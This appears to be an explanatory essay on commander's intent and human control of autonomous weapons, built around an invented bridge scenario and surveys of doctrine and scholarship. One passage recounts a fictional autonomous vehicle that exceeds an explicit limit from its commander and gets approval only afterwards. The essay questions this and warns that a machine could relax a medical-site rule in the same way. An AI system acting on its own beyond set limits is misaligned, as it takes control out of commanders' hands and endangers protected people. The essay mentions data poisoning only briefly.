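# Human-machine teaming and the supply of commander's intent to autonomous weapons

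## Commander's intent, autonomous weapons and the human role

In human-machine teaming, people and partly autonomous systems share the tasks of one mission. In armed forces, the machines are often uncrewed aircraft, some of them armed, along with the software that pools their sensor data. Such machines can find, follow and strike a target, but armed forces still rely on people to set the purpose of the operation and to judge whether to use force in each case. The commander, who gives the order and holds authority over the force, sets the purpose. The operator directs and watches the machines during the mission.

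Long before machines could act on a commander's purpose, soldiers passed it down the chain of command in a short paragraph called the commander's intent. One person writes it for others with much the same training, and it leaves a good deal unsaid. Much of the argument about human-machine teams concerns whether the paragraph can still convey that purpose when software has to carry it out.

### The parts of a commander's intent

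A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, key tasks and desired end state, which lets subordinates act when the plan no longer fits. Under the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a subordinate who knows the intent should be able to achieve the result the commander wants without further orders. The statement should probably be no longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Commanders write it themselves and, where they can, deliver it face to face so that subordinates can ask what a phrase means.

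The purpose is the reason for the operation, stated in terms of what the higher commander is trying to do. Key tasks are the significant things the force as a whole, rather than any one unit, must do, such as holding ground or having a particular effect on the enemy. The commander gives a reason for each task so that subordinates can tell whether it still makes sense after circumstances change. The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants when the operation ends, which may cover the friendly force, the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population.

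The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* treats the purpose of a mission as lasting, while the tasks may change as the situation develops. If the enemy takes another road, a good subordinate moves the roadblock to serve the same purpose. For the U.S. Army, the intent also limits a subordinate's initiative during the fighting, so a unit that completes a key task in a way that ruins the end state has exceeded that limit, even if it broke no written rule.

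### Prussian origins of mission command

The wider practice, mission command, is to tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to decide how. It is common doctrine across NATO, and the *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) describes it as centralised intent with decentralised execution. Under *AJP-01*, NATO's senior doctrine manual, a mission sets out who, what, when, where and why. The commander who receives the task decides how to carry it out, unless political, legal or military restraints, or the need to coordinate several units, require stricter instructions.

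Prussian reformers started towards command by intent after Napoleon beat their army at Jena in 1806. Officers at the front often understood a battle better than the general staff did, but they could seize a passing chance only if they had the authority to act on what they saw. The problem grew worse in the industrial age, when field armies passed a million men and outgrew the means of communicating with them. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper by U.S. Army researchers, traces the origin of command by intent to this period. According to the paper, Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, dealt with the problem mostly by selecting and training officers so alike that each could predict what the others would do without exchanging messages.

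Moltke also distrusted long plans, because nothing in them was certain past the first clash with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only essential orders, with a principal objective and specific missions, and to leave the tactics to subordinates on the spot. After wars against Denmark, Austria and France, the German army wrote this method into its regulations of 1888. Subordinates had to act on the situation as they found it, even against earlier instructions, provided they stayed within their commander's intent.

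An American exchange from the same period shows how a commander could check that a subordinate had understood his purpose. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant asked William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and push as far as he could into enemy country. Grant left the plan of campaign to Sherman but asked to see it early. In a reply dated six days later, Sherman set out his plan and put the aim in his own words, including that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. The U.S. Army's field regulations of 1905 stated the general rule that the author of an order should avoid detailed instructions and stress the aim when the order will take a long time to arrive or the author cannot foresee the conditions.

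Acting on a commander's intent has always taken more than a well-written statement of it. According to NATO, doing so when communications are poor depends on a high degree of unity in thinking and action, which takes common training and time to build. Under U.S. Army doctrine, commanders tighten or relax control according to factors that include the unit's training, their trust in it, and how ambiguous the legal and ethical position is. A commander who delegates authority keeps the responsibility. A machine lacks the background that people gain from years in the same schools and units, so engineers have to build a substitute and commanders have to find out how far they can rely on it.

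### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition closely follows the U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs such weapons in the American forces. States have not agreed on an international definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the American categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and hardly at all on how advanced the software is.

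A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot launches at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself after launch. The operator of such a system is "in the loop" because a person must approve each engagement. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person "on the loop" watches and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The U.S. Department of Defense counts such a weapon as autonomous because it can engage without a person's approval. One use the department foresees is defending bases and crewed vessels against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Full autonomy, in which no operator intervenes after activation, is commonly called "out of the loop".

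An operator in the loop does not have to choose each target individually. Under the American directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, and that choice covers every vehicle in it. Choosing a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count as operator selection. The same aircraft can therefore be a semi-autonomous weapon when the operator selects one column on the screen, and an autonomous weapon when it is free to attack any tank it finds. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, although an unarmed aircraft may well supply the sighting on which an armed one fires.

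American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but it requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that had called for a ban.

### An invented case: the bridge

In this invented case, one operator directs twelve uncrewed aircraft, four of them armed, near a bridge that leads to a town. The commander wants to keep enemy armour from crossing the bridge before dawn so that the townspeople can get out. The bridge must stay usable, and nobody may attack within 300 metres of a medical site. During the night seven vehicles approach, and two of them may be ambulances. Then the radio link between the operator and the aircraft fails for twelve minutes.

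In doctrinal terms, the purpose is the evacuation and the key task is to hold enemy armour off the bridge until dawn. The end state is an empty town, a usable bridge and no enemy armour across it. The 300-metre rule is a restraint on how the task is done, which NATO doctrine allows a commander to impose. Blowing up the bridge and firing on everything that moves along the road are the two surest ways to do the key task, but both are wrong.

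The order also doesn't cover ambulances travelling in the same column as armour, what to do if the last buses leave at three in the morning, or what the aircraft should do while nobody can reach them. A human lieutenant would fill most of these gaps by reasoning from the purpose, and might get some of them wrong.

Lost links are a common hazard. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Matthew Corbett, a U.S. Army intelligence officer, describes how jamming in Ukraine cuts the connection between drones and their operators. All but a few drones need a person to fly them, navigate and guide them over the last stretch to the target. Twelve minutes is also long enough for a column moving at 30 kilometres an hour to cover six kilometres of road.

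### From detection to strike

An attack on the column would involve several steps, and a person can take part in any of them. The U.S. Department of Defense lets software in a semi-autonomous weapon perform most of these steps, so long as the operator still chooses the targets. At the bridge, the steps would occur roughly in this order.

| Step | What happens at the bridge | Where a person can stand |
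|---|---|---|
| Activation | The aircraft take off with their tasks and limits loaded | The commander sets the purpose and the limits; the operator activates the weapons |
| Acquisition | A sensor picks up something on the road | The operator chooses where the aircraft look |
| Tracking | Software joins repeated detections into seven moving tracks | The operator can check whether one track is really two vehicles |
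| Identification | Software gives each track a label, with two marked as possible ambulances | The operator can compare label and image, or send an unarmed aircraft closer |
| Cueing | The display draws attention to the column | The operator decides how long to look, and at what |
| Selection | The choice falls on particular vehicles, or on the column as a group | In the loop, the operator makes the choice; on the loop, the operator can overrule it |
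| Priority and timing | Software ranks the selected vehicles and picks the moment to fire | The operator can hold fire until the column is clear of a medical site |
| Guidance | The munition homes in | The operator can break off the attack if the weapon permits it and the link works |

The legal categories depend on a person's role in selecting targets, but earlier steps also shape the attack. The operator works from a fused picture, a display of tracks and labels that software makes by combining data from several sensors. If the software has labelled an ambulance as an armoured car, a person in the loop may approve the attack in good faith. Someone who takes no part in selection may still have shaped the attack heavily by restricting its area, hours and types of target before take-off. An observer can therefore infer fairly little about a person's influence over the whole attack from whether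 they took part in one step.

The radio failure affects each arrangement differently. With the operator in the loop, the aircraft cannot attack a newly found target for twelve minutes, and the armour may reach the bridge in that time. But if the operator selected the whole column just before the link dropped, the aircraft could go on to attack all seven vehicles and still fit the American definition of semi-autonomous, even though the question of the ambulances was unsettled. With the operator on the loop, the aircraft can still attack during the failure, but the operator can no longer veto an attack. The weapon is then unsupervised until the link returns, unless its designers made it hold fire whenever it loses contact.

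### Four views and four questions

There are four broad positions on how to divide this work between people and machines. The first is that machines should do the sensing and predicting, while people make the judgements about goals and the use of force. The second is that a person exercises enough control by setting tasks and limits before launch, even if nobody can contact the aircraft afterwards. Corbett comes close to this position for reconnaissance missions. The third, held by many who argue for meaningful human control, the standard that people must keep real influence over the use of force, is that a person should control each attack. The fourth, more sceptical position is that the human will mostly approve what the machine proposes, whatever the rules require.

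People who hold these views disagree about four matters in particular:

- Translating intent: whether anyone can put a purpose such as the evacuation into a form that machines carry out, including what the commander left unsaid, for instance whether a rule about medical sites extends to an ambulance on the move.
- Reading sensor data: whether the operator can tell from the fused picture what the two doubtful vehicles are, and how much confidence the labels deserve.
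- Attention and time: whether one person can follow twelve aircraft and seven vehicles closely enough to judge anything in the minutes available.
- Law and responsibility: what the commander has to establish before giving the order, and who answers for it if one of the burning vehicles turns out to be an ambulance.

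## The view that machines sense and predict while people judge

The case for this division of work starts by dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay set out this framework in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an essay for the Brookings Institution, and developed it in a journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021). They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from what is already known. Software that labels a shape on the road as a tank is predicting, even though the tank is already there. Judgement means settling what matters and how much. Its fullest military form is specifying what a force should achieve and what it must not do, so a commander's intent is, in these terms, almost all judgement.

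In the bridge case, the decision to fire requires both a prediction and a judgement. Suppose the software gives a one in five chance that a vehicle is an ambulance. The commander must still judge how much worse it would be to destroy an ambulance than to let one armoured vehicle through. Call that ratio *r*. If the commander simply weighed one outcome against the other, firing would make sense only when the chance of an ambulance was below 1/(1 + *r*). If *r* is 3, the limit is 25 per cent and the aircraft would fire. If *r* is 9, the limit is 10 per cent and they would hold fire. A real commander isn't free to pick any ratio, because the law of war protects ambulances. But sensors can't supply the ratio either, since a better camera changes only the estimated chance that the vehicle is an ambulance.

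### Why cheap prediction might make judgement more valuable

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machine learning to increase demand for human judgement. Their argument applies an ordinary rule of economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter, because the two go together. Similarly, machine learning has made prediction easier, so armed forces will make many more predictions, and someone has to decide what to do about each.

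They find the same pattern in earlier military technology. Mechanisation let machines do more of the moving and firing, and digital networks later let them collect and pass on more of the data. Each time, people moved into other parts of the work. For example, guided weapons allowed smaller forces to hit targets precisely, but choosing those targets well required larger headquarters and better-educated staff.

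This history supports the argument only as long as machines can't also judge, because a machine that could judge would replace people. Goldfarb and Lindsay think machines can't judge because machines don't understand why a prediction matters or when it stops mattering. They wrote before software agents could draft plans and carry them out, and they attributed nearly every AI success up to then to prediction.

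They also allow an exception that is important for weapons. If people can define the exact conditions for an action in advance, one judgement can cover many cases, and machines can do the rest. Authority then tends to move up to the commander who writes the rule. Where cases differ too much for a rule, each prediction needs a fresh judgement, and authority moves down to whoever is on the spot. They compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, while the treatment for others, such as diabetes or depression, depends on the patient.

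Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how good the data are and how hard the judgement is. The last column below applies their scheme to the bridge.

| Data | Judgement | Who should do the work | Their example | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Defined | Machines | Logistics and administration | Rotating the twelve aircraft so that some are always overhead |
| Sparse | Defined | Automation is possible but risky | Targeting errors | Firing at night on any vehicle that the software labels as armour |
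| Plentiful | Difficult | People and machines together | Intelligence and planning | Working out from hours of video where the column is going and how to stop it |
| Sparse | Difficult | People | Strategy and command | Deciding how much risk to the evacuation a usable bridge is worth |

"Machines predict, people judge" is a fair summary of only the row on intelligence and planning. In the row on targeting errors, the goal is clear enough, but the prediction may be wrong, and a person who supplies only values will not catch the mistake. Goldfarb and Lindsay recognize this, and they expect a great deal of junior personnel, who must look at a system's predictions, ask whether the data behind them are reliable, and decide how the machine can serve the mission. They borrow the idea of the "strategic corporal" from the American general Charles Krulak, who argued that a junior soldier's choices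 can have political consequences, and add that the corporal will now also have to be able to reprogram the equipment.

An enemy would also have good reason to target the human part. Goldfarb and Lindsay foresee opponents who poison training data, change the problem the software was built to solve, or stir up moral controversy to divide an alliance. Near the bridge, an enemy who noticed that the aircraft held fire around ambulances could paint red crosses on its trucks. Recognizing red crosses more accurately would then make matters worse, and someone would have to work out that the symbol no longer reliably marked ambulances, as it had an hour earlier.

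### Centaur teams

Paul Scharre, a former U.S. Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the American directive on autonomous weapons, divided the work similarly, by comparing what people and machines do well. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015), he argued that machines are faster and more precise at repetitive, well-structured tasks but "brittle", meaning that they fail badly outside the conditions their programmers had in mind. People are slower but can adapt and cope with ambiguity. He argued that the best system would combine the two, with people commanding at the level of the mission instead of performing every task by hand.

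Scharre called this a "centaur", after the creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. The name came from chess. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue, he promoted a form of the game in which a player consults a chess program before choosing a move. For some years these pairs beat both people and programs playing alone. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015), Scharre inferred directly from this result that hybrid teams would also be the best in combat.

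The chess evidence now counts against Scharre's view, as he acknowledged in the U.S. Army War College's podcast episode *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (2023). Chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds nothing and "just gets in the way". Scharre had also made his 2015 claim about brittle machines conditional on there being no major advance in brain-like computing, such as neural networks. That advance came, and by 2023 he was describing a language model that matched people on the bar exam and said that the pace of the previous two years had surprised him.

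Two parts of the centaur argument hold even though chess no longer supports it. The first is that war is much less orderly than chess. A chess program has a fixed board, full information and an opponent who has to obey the rules, whereas an enemy commander can do things that nobody put into the training data. The second is Scharre's view that people should make some decisions about force even when a machine could make them more accurately, because taking responsibility for those decisions is the core of the military profession.

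A Cold War incident is a stronger example than chess. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre's report for the Center for a New American Security, describes how a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on the night of 26 September 1983. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning up. He reasoned that the United States would never start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov had no better sensor than the machine, so he relied on his idea of what an attack would be for, which is close to what a subordinate uses when acting on a commander's intent.

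Petrov's is only one case, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done with the warning. He was also judging whether a prediction was true, which a simple reading of the division between machine prediction and human judgment would assign to the machine. The episode supports letting people question predictions more than it supports limiting them to questions of value.

### Human judgement in the American directive

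Scharre's working group wrote the directive in 2012, and the Department of Defense reissued it in 2023. Its clause on "appropriate levels of human judgment" places a duty on designers but does not require a person to approve each strike. Such a requirement would conflict with the directive's permission for autonomous weapons.

Human judgement can therefore enter well before the attack, and the U.S. Department of Defense sets conditions meant to keep that judgement effective until then. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. At the bridge, the radio link is down and the aircraft can't get input, so it must break off if it can't complete the attack within those limits. Designers must also make the controls clear to a trained operator and show the state of the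 system, and the relevant personnel must be able to understand and audit the technology and its data sources. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

The strictest check is a senior review. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. The weapon needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. A substantial change to the weapon's software, targets or operating setting requires another review.

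Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vessels or deployed drones against objects such as missiles, and some non-lethal systems. The four armed aircraft at the bridge need no review if they can attack only what the operator has selected, but they do need one if they also have a mode in which they find and attack armour on their own, even if this operator never switches it on.

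How much judgement is appropriate remains open. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the standard has no formal definition, and that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate. They said the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates. A ship's gun with four seconds to stop a missile shouldn't have the same rule as an aircraft with an hour to watch a road. But the vagueness also makes it hard for an outsider to tell when a commander has fallen short of the standard.

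The same article gives an example of a judgement that goes out of date. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person judged the formation to be a target, but it no longer exists, and it is unclear whether the swarm may search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. The column near the bridge could scatter in the same way during the twelve minutes without a link, and the two possible ambulances could end up anywhere.

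In practice, armed forces may keep more human control than the directive requires. Just Security cites Anduril, an American arms company whose Altius drones can carry out an entire attack by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Officials sometimes describe this practice as though it were the rule. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", in a report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The 2023 directive does not require this, and the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it.

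### British and Australian formulas

Britain and Australia, two close American allies, used different terms. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepted that this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand. In a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Australia described a "system of control" covering a weapon's whole life, from legal review, design and testing to training, rules of engagement and the evaluation of attacks.

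Under the American formula, designers must leave room for judgement, which is a mental act. The British term, "involvement", is looser, since a person can be involved in an attack without judging much. The Australian approach depends least on any one moment or person, because control belongs to the institution as a whole. In the bridge case, an inquiry under the British or American formula would examine what this commander and this operator were able to decide. An inquiry under the Australian formula would give equal attention to the people who tested the ambulance recognition a year earlier. None of the three countries required a person to approve every strike, so all three formulas are also compatible with the view that orders given in advance are enough control.

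### The 2026 memorandum and the call for a statute

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026, according to the Office of the Federal Register. It requires the defense secretary to update the American directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The new version must ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command.

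Unlike the directive, Trump's memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". It refers instead to accountability, which stays with commanders and heads of agencies, and to "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A commander can be accountable for an attack that nobody judged at the time, and can correct a system only after it has gone wrong. An update based only on those two ideas would require less than the 2023 clause does, but the memorandum does not oblige the Pentagon to drop the clause.

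The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The update was still pending when Just Security published its article during that period. Any text issued since would supersede the 2023 rules described above.

Some campaigners want Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in decisions to use lethal force, because a law would be harder to change than a directive, which the executive branch can rewrite by itself. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for such a minimum, mainly on military grounds. ARI accepts that autonomy is valuable where communications fail or commanders have to decide fast, but argues that current AI is most fragile in those conditions. A legal definition of human judgement would also have to work for both the ship's gun and the aircraft, a difficulty that led American diplomats to defend a vague standard.

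### What the Air Force's experiments measured

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force tested the division of work in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software companies and military personnel worked together on problems in battle management, the job of deciding which aircraft, sensors and weapons should deal with which threat. The Air Force compared the output of teams using the software with that of people working without it.

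After the second sprint, the Air Force reported that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated thirty times as many options as people working alone. Major General Robert Claude of the U.S. Space Force, who was involved in the effort, said in September 2025 that the machine produced courses of action much faster but that not all were workable.

The Air Force ran the trials and measured the results, and it has an interest in the programme's success. The experiments also took place in a simulated battle, where an unworkable plan has no real consequences. Within those limits, the results fit Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecast well. When there are thirty times as many options and some are bad, a person who can tell good from bad becomes more valuable. However, that person does not have thirty times as much time, and a count of options does not show how carefully anyone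 examined them.

### Plans that already contain value choices

The software in DASH proposed courses of action as well as making predictions, which makes the line between prediction and judgement hard to draw. Suppose planning software near the bridge offers the operator three plans: strike the column six kilometres out, block the road ahead of it, or wait and attack close to the bridge. To rank them, the software has to weigh armour destroyed against aircraft lost, munitions spent, damage to the road and the danger to the two possible ambulances. Those weights are value choices, set before the operator sees the plans. The software may never show the operator a fourth plan, such as sending an unarmed aircraft low over the column to see whether those two vehicles turn off.

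The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who debated Scharre in the U.S. Army War College podcast, thinks the centaur model has the roles of people and machines reversed. Machines have turned out to be good at planning and calculation but poor at physical work such as emptying a wastepaper basket. Sparrow and his co-author Adam Henschke therefore expect many future teams to be "minotaurs", with a machine as the head and people as the body. Even if the machine has no formal authority, its advice can carry the force of an order if few people dare to override it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that more likely. Sparrow also warns that the promise to leave people the interesting work is a sales pitch.

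*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, sets a demanding standard for the operator, who must be able to compare the machine's proposals critically, with enough time and enough knowledge of the system's limits. An operator who lacks these is still formally in the loop but is only accepting the machine's proposals. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) responds to the argument that people have already exercised their judgement in developing and testing the system. The paper concedes that a person need not decide at every step, but argues that earlier judgement made too far from the outcome no longer achieves what people wanted from it, such as keeping the system safe or showing who is responsible.

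American rules may not cover this software. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and a program that only recommends a strike arguably is not a weapon system. The four aircraft could then be exempt from senior review as semi-autonomous weapons, because an operator selects every target, and the software that narrowed the operator's choice to three plans would get no senior review either. Just Security raises a similar doubt about AI agents that propose courses of action, and suggests that the update should settle how to classify them.

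Defenders of the division can reasonably reply that Goldfarb and Lindsay describe planning as a mixture of prediction and judgement, and expect people to put a lot of effort into guiding and auditing the machine. In their view, if the software weighs lost aircraft against endangered ambulances, the commander should set that weight openly before take-off. A person still makes the value choice, but makes it earlier. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that software that takes over the technical detail could leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack complies with the law of war, although the paper allows that this would happen "in a perfect world".

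The answer works when the weights are numbers that a commander can read and change. If a planner scores each option with a formula, the commander can see that it counts an ambulance as nine times as important as an armoured car, and can object. A language model that writes a plan in prose may have no such number. How it ranks options comes from its training, and nobody in the chain of command chose it. The operator can ask why the model ranked the early strike first and will get a fluent explanation, but has little means of checking whether the explanation describes how the model reached the ranking.

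## The view that orders given in advance are control enough

A commander who decides before take-off how much weight to give an ambulance has made a judgement that will govern an attack hours later. On the second view, a commander could make all the necessary judgements this way. Navies have long sent ships beyond the reach of messages, and a captain out of contact remains in the chain of command. His orders set the purpose and the limits, and he has authority to decide the rest. Supporters argue that if this is enough control over a captain, it can be enough control over an aircraft that loses its radio link for twelve minutes.

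### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, worked out in *Meaningful Human Command* what such an order for a machine might contain. Devitt starts from the problem of time. Soldiers can rehearse some ethical choices, such as whom to treat first, until they can make them quickly, but nobody can speed up careful deliberation this way. Some autonomous systems, such as missile defences, act too fast for a person to follow. Others, such as a vessel crossing deep ocean at a few knots, do so little for so long that the person watching stops paying attention. Devitt therefore asks whether a person could deliberate beforehand and authorise the machine's actions in something like a contract.

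Devitt's model is the advance care directive, a document in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Patients began using them in the 1970s to refuse measures like tube feeding near the end of life. A person makes a decision, other people act on it later, and somebody may die as a result. A directive also carries more legal weight if the patient had long, well-informed conversations with doctors than if the subject came up only once. Devitt applies the same test to commanders. In her view, a commander who saw only some of the facts, or signed under pressure, has not freely authorised anything and can't properly bear responsibility.

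Her "advance control directive" would require long preparation. The commander would work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience. They would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until a person could follow each decision. The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the commander's goals, values and appetite for risk, and separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's. During the mission, the machine would compare what its sensors pick up with the scenarios in the directive and act within its limits. When contact resumed, the machine would send the commander a record.

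Orders for people leave them room to "get the job done", a phrase Devitt borrows. She expects orders for machines to be more analytical, with many more options and an authorised course of action for each of a wide range of situations. The commander's paragraph about the bridge would become a long document covering a red cross seen inside an armoured column, a column that splits in two, and a link that fails halfway through an attack. It would also have to cover inaction, as in Devitt's example of an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat carrying the commander's fellow citizens and could help only by giving away its position.

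A document like that loses the brevity that makes a commander's intent easy to remember, and it closely resembles the detailed plans Moltke distrusted. Devitt quotes Moltke on this point and cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. She concludes that both commanders and machines must be agile, but in her scheme the machine mostly carries out steps that people chose beforehand.

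Advance care directives have been of some use in medicine, for example to patients with dementia, but she acknowledges extensive evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions for which they can plan, and that the machine won't revise what they agreed. This reply suits narrowly defined missions. Her less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and a torpedo sent to disable a ship. The reply is much harder to apply to a road that armour, ambulances and buses all use.

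Another weakness of the analogy is that commanders, unlike patients, sign for other people's bodies. Devitt answers that commanders also take a risk, because they may face legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. That risk may be enough to make them careful, but it doesn't supply the consent that gives a patient's directive its authority. The people in the two possible ambulances haven't consented to the commander's orders.

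Devitt argues that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, a directive should set out the justification so that others can examine it. She uses Australia as a case study but notes that the country has not committed to the idea.

### Mission command for machines

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, adopt Devitt's phrase and tie it more closely to military doctrine. They define meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system by an operator who can intervene. They find it paradoxical to field autonomous machines and then restrict their autonomy to allow such control. Constant supervision also slows the machine to human speed and needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can attack. They propose that the commander keep authority over what the machine does and why, and let the machine work out how.

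They illustrate this with a fictional story in which a soldier is badly wounded and enemy air defences keep helicopters away. The commander gives an uncrewed ground vehicle a spoken order to take the soldier to hospital. The vehicle proposes three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow. The commander picks the partly covered route and puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure rises above the normal limit. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It then repeats the mission back.

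The vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down. That adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, so the vehicle simply informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander hears of the detour partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, the doctrinal term for acting independently within the commander's intent. It was probably the right choice, since waiting under the trees for a signal could have cost the soldier's life. But the vehicle exceeded an explicit limit and got approval only afterwards. Suppose the aircraft near the bridge behaved the same way when the link was down and the column passed 250 metres from a clinic. They would treat the 300-metre rule as another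 limit to relax for the sake of the evacuation. A lieutenant would know that 5 per cent was a planning figure, unlike the distance from a clinic, but a machine could not learn the difference from the order in the story.

Defenders of this view can fix the problem by marking whether the machine may relax each limit. Devitt's directive, which separates permitted from prohibited actions, has a place for such marks. But planners have to foresee each kind of limit, so the machine can use its initiative only in ways they anticipated.

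In 2020 R. J. Bunker, writing for the Association of the United States Army, rated which principles of mission command could apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise his ratings for six principles that recur in Western doctrine.

| Principle | Bunker's rating | Hepworth and colleagues' rating | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine can't trust the commander |
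| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" | The machine can hold a working model of the mission, though it doesn't understand it as a person would |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | The intent supplies goals and limits within which the machine can plan |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Such orders state the result and the constraints and leave the method open |
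| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | The vehicle worked out its detour from the intent |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Machines can quantify risks and compare them |

Four ratings rise from mixed to yes. Hepworth and colleagues credit recent advances in AI and their literature review, but they support each rating largely with a story they wrote themselves. A story can clarify what they mean by initiative, but it can't show that any existing vehicle has it.

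The rating for shared understanding is the hardest to accept, because Hepworth and colleagues point out later in the same chapter that researchers have studied only how well people understand machines, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". The rating for risk acceptance combines two activities that Goldfarb and Lindsay would separate. The vehicle predicted the danger on each route, but the commander chose which danger to accept. Mutual trust, the only principle that fails outright, appears in five of the six doctrines that Hepworth and colleagues compared.

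Unlike Devitt, who wants to tie every action to a specific accountable person, they would rely on the controls and norms of the whole unit, both people and machines. This makes it harder to name the person who should have seen a problem coming.

### Building the choices into the software

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the U.S. National Defense University propose that people translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights in the algorithm before it runs. They argue that human approval of each strike comes too late. By the time a person is asked to approve one, the software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving little to choose. The same problem arises when planning software shows the operator three plans and leaves out a fourth. They also reject requiring approval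 at every earlier step, because that would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive.

Their model, called SYNTHComm, resembles the way an engineer filters a signal. They describe a machine's behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast components, written *A*(*f*), where *f* is frequency. The slow components include the commander's intent, policy limits and long-term objectives. The fast ones are reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), strengthens or weakens each component according to the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the conditions at the time. Applying the weights to the behaviour gives *S*(*f*), what the machine actually does. On the simplest reading, this is multiplication:

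*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*)

Similarly, a listener can turn down the treble on a stereo and leave the bass alone. At the bridge, the evacuation would be bass, and chasing a single vehicle that turns off the road would be treble. A commander who wanted caution during the radio failure could have the software turn down the treble whenever the link dropped.

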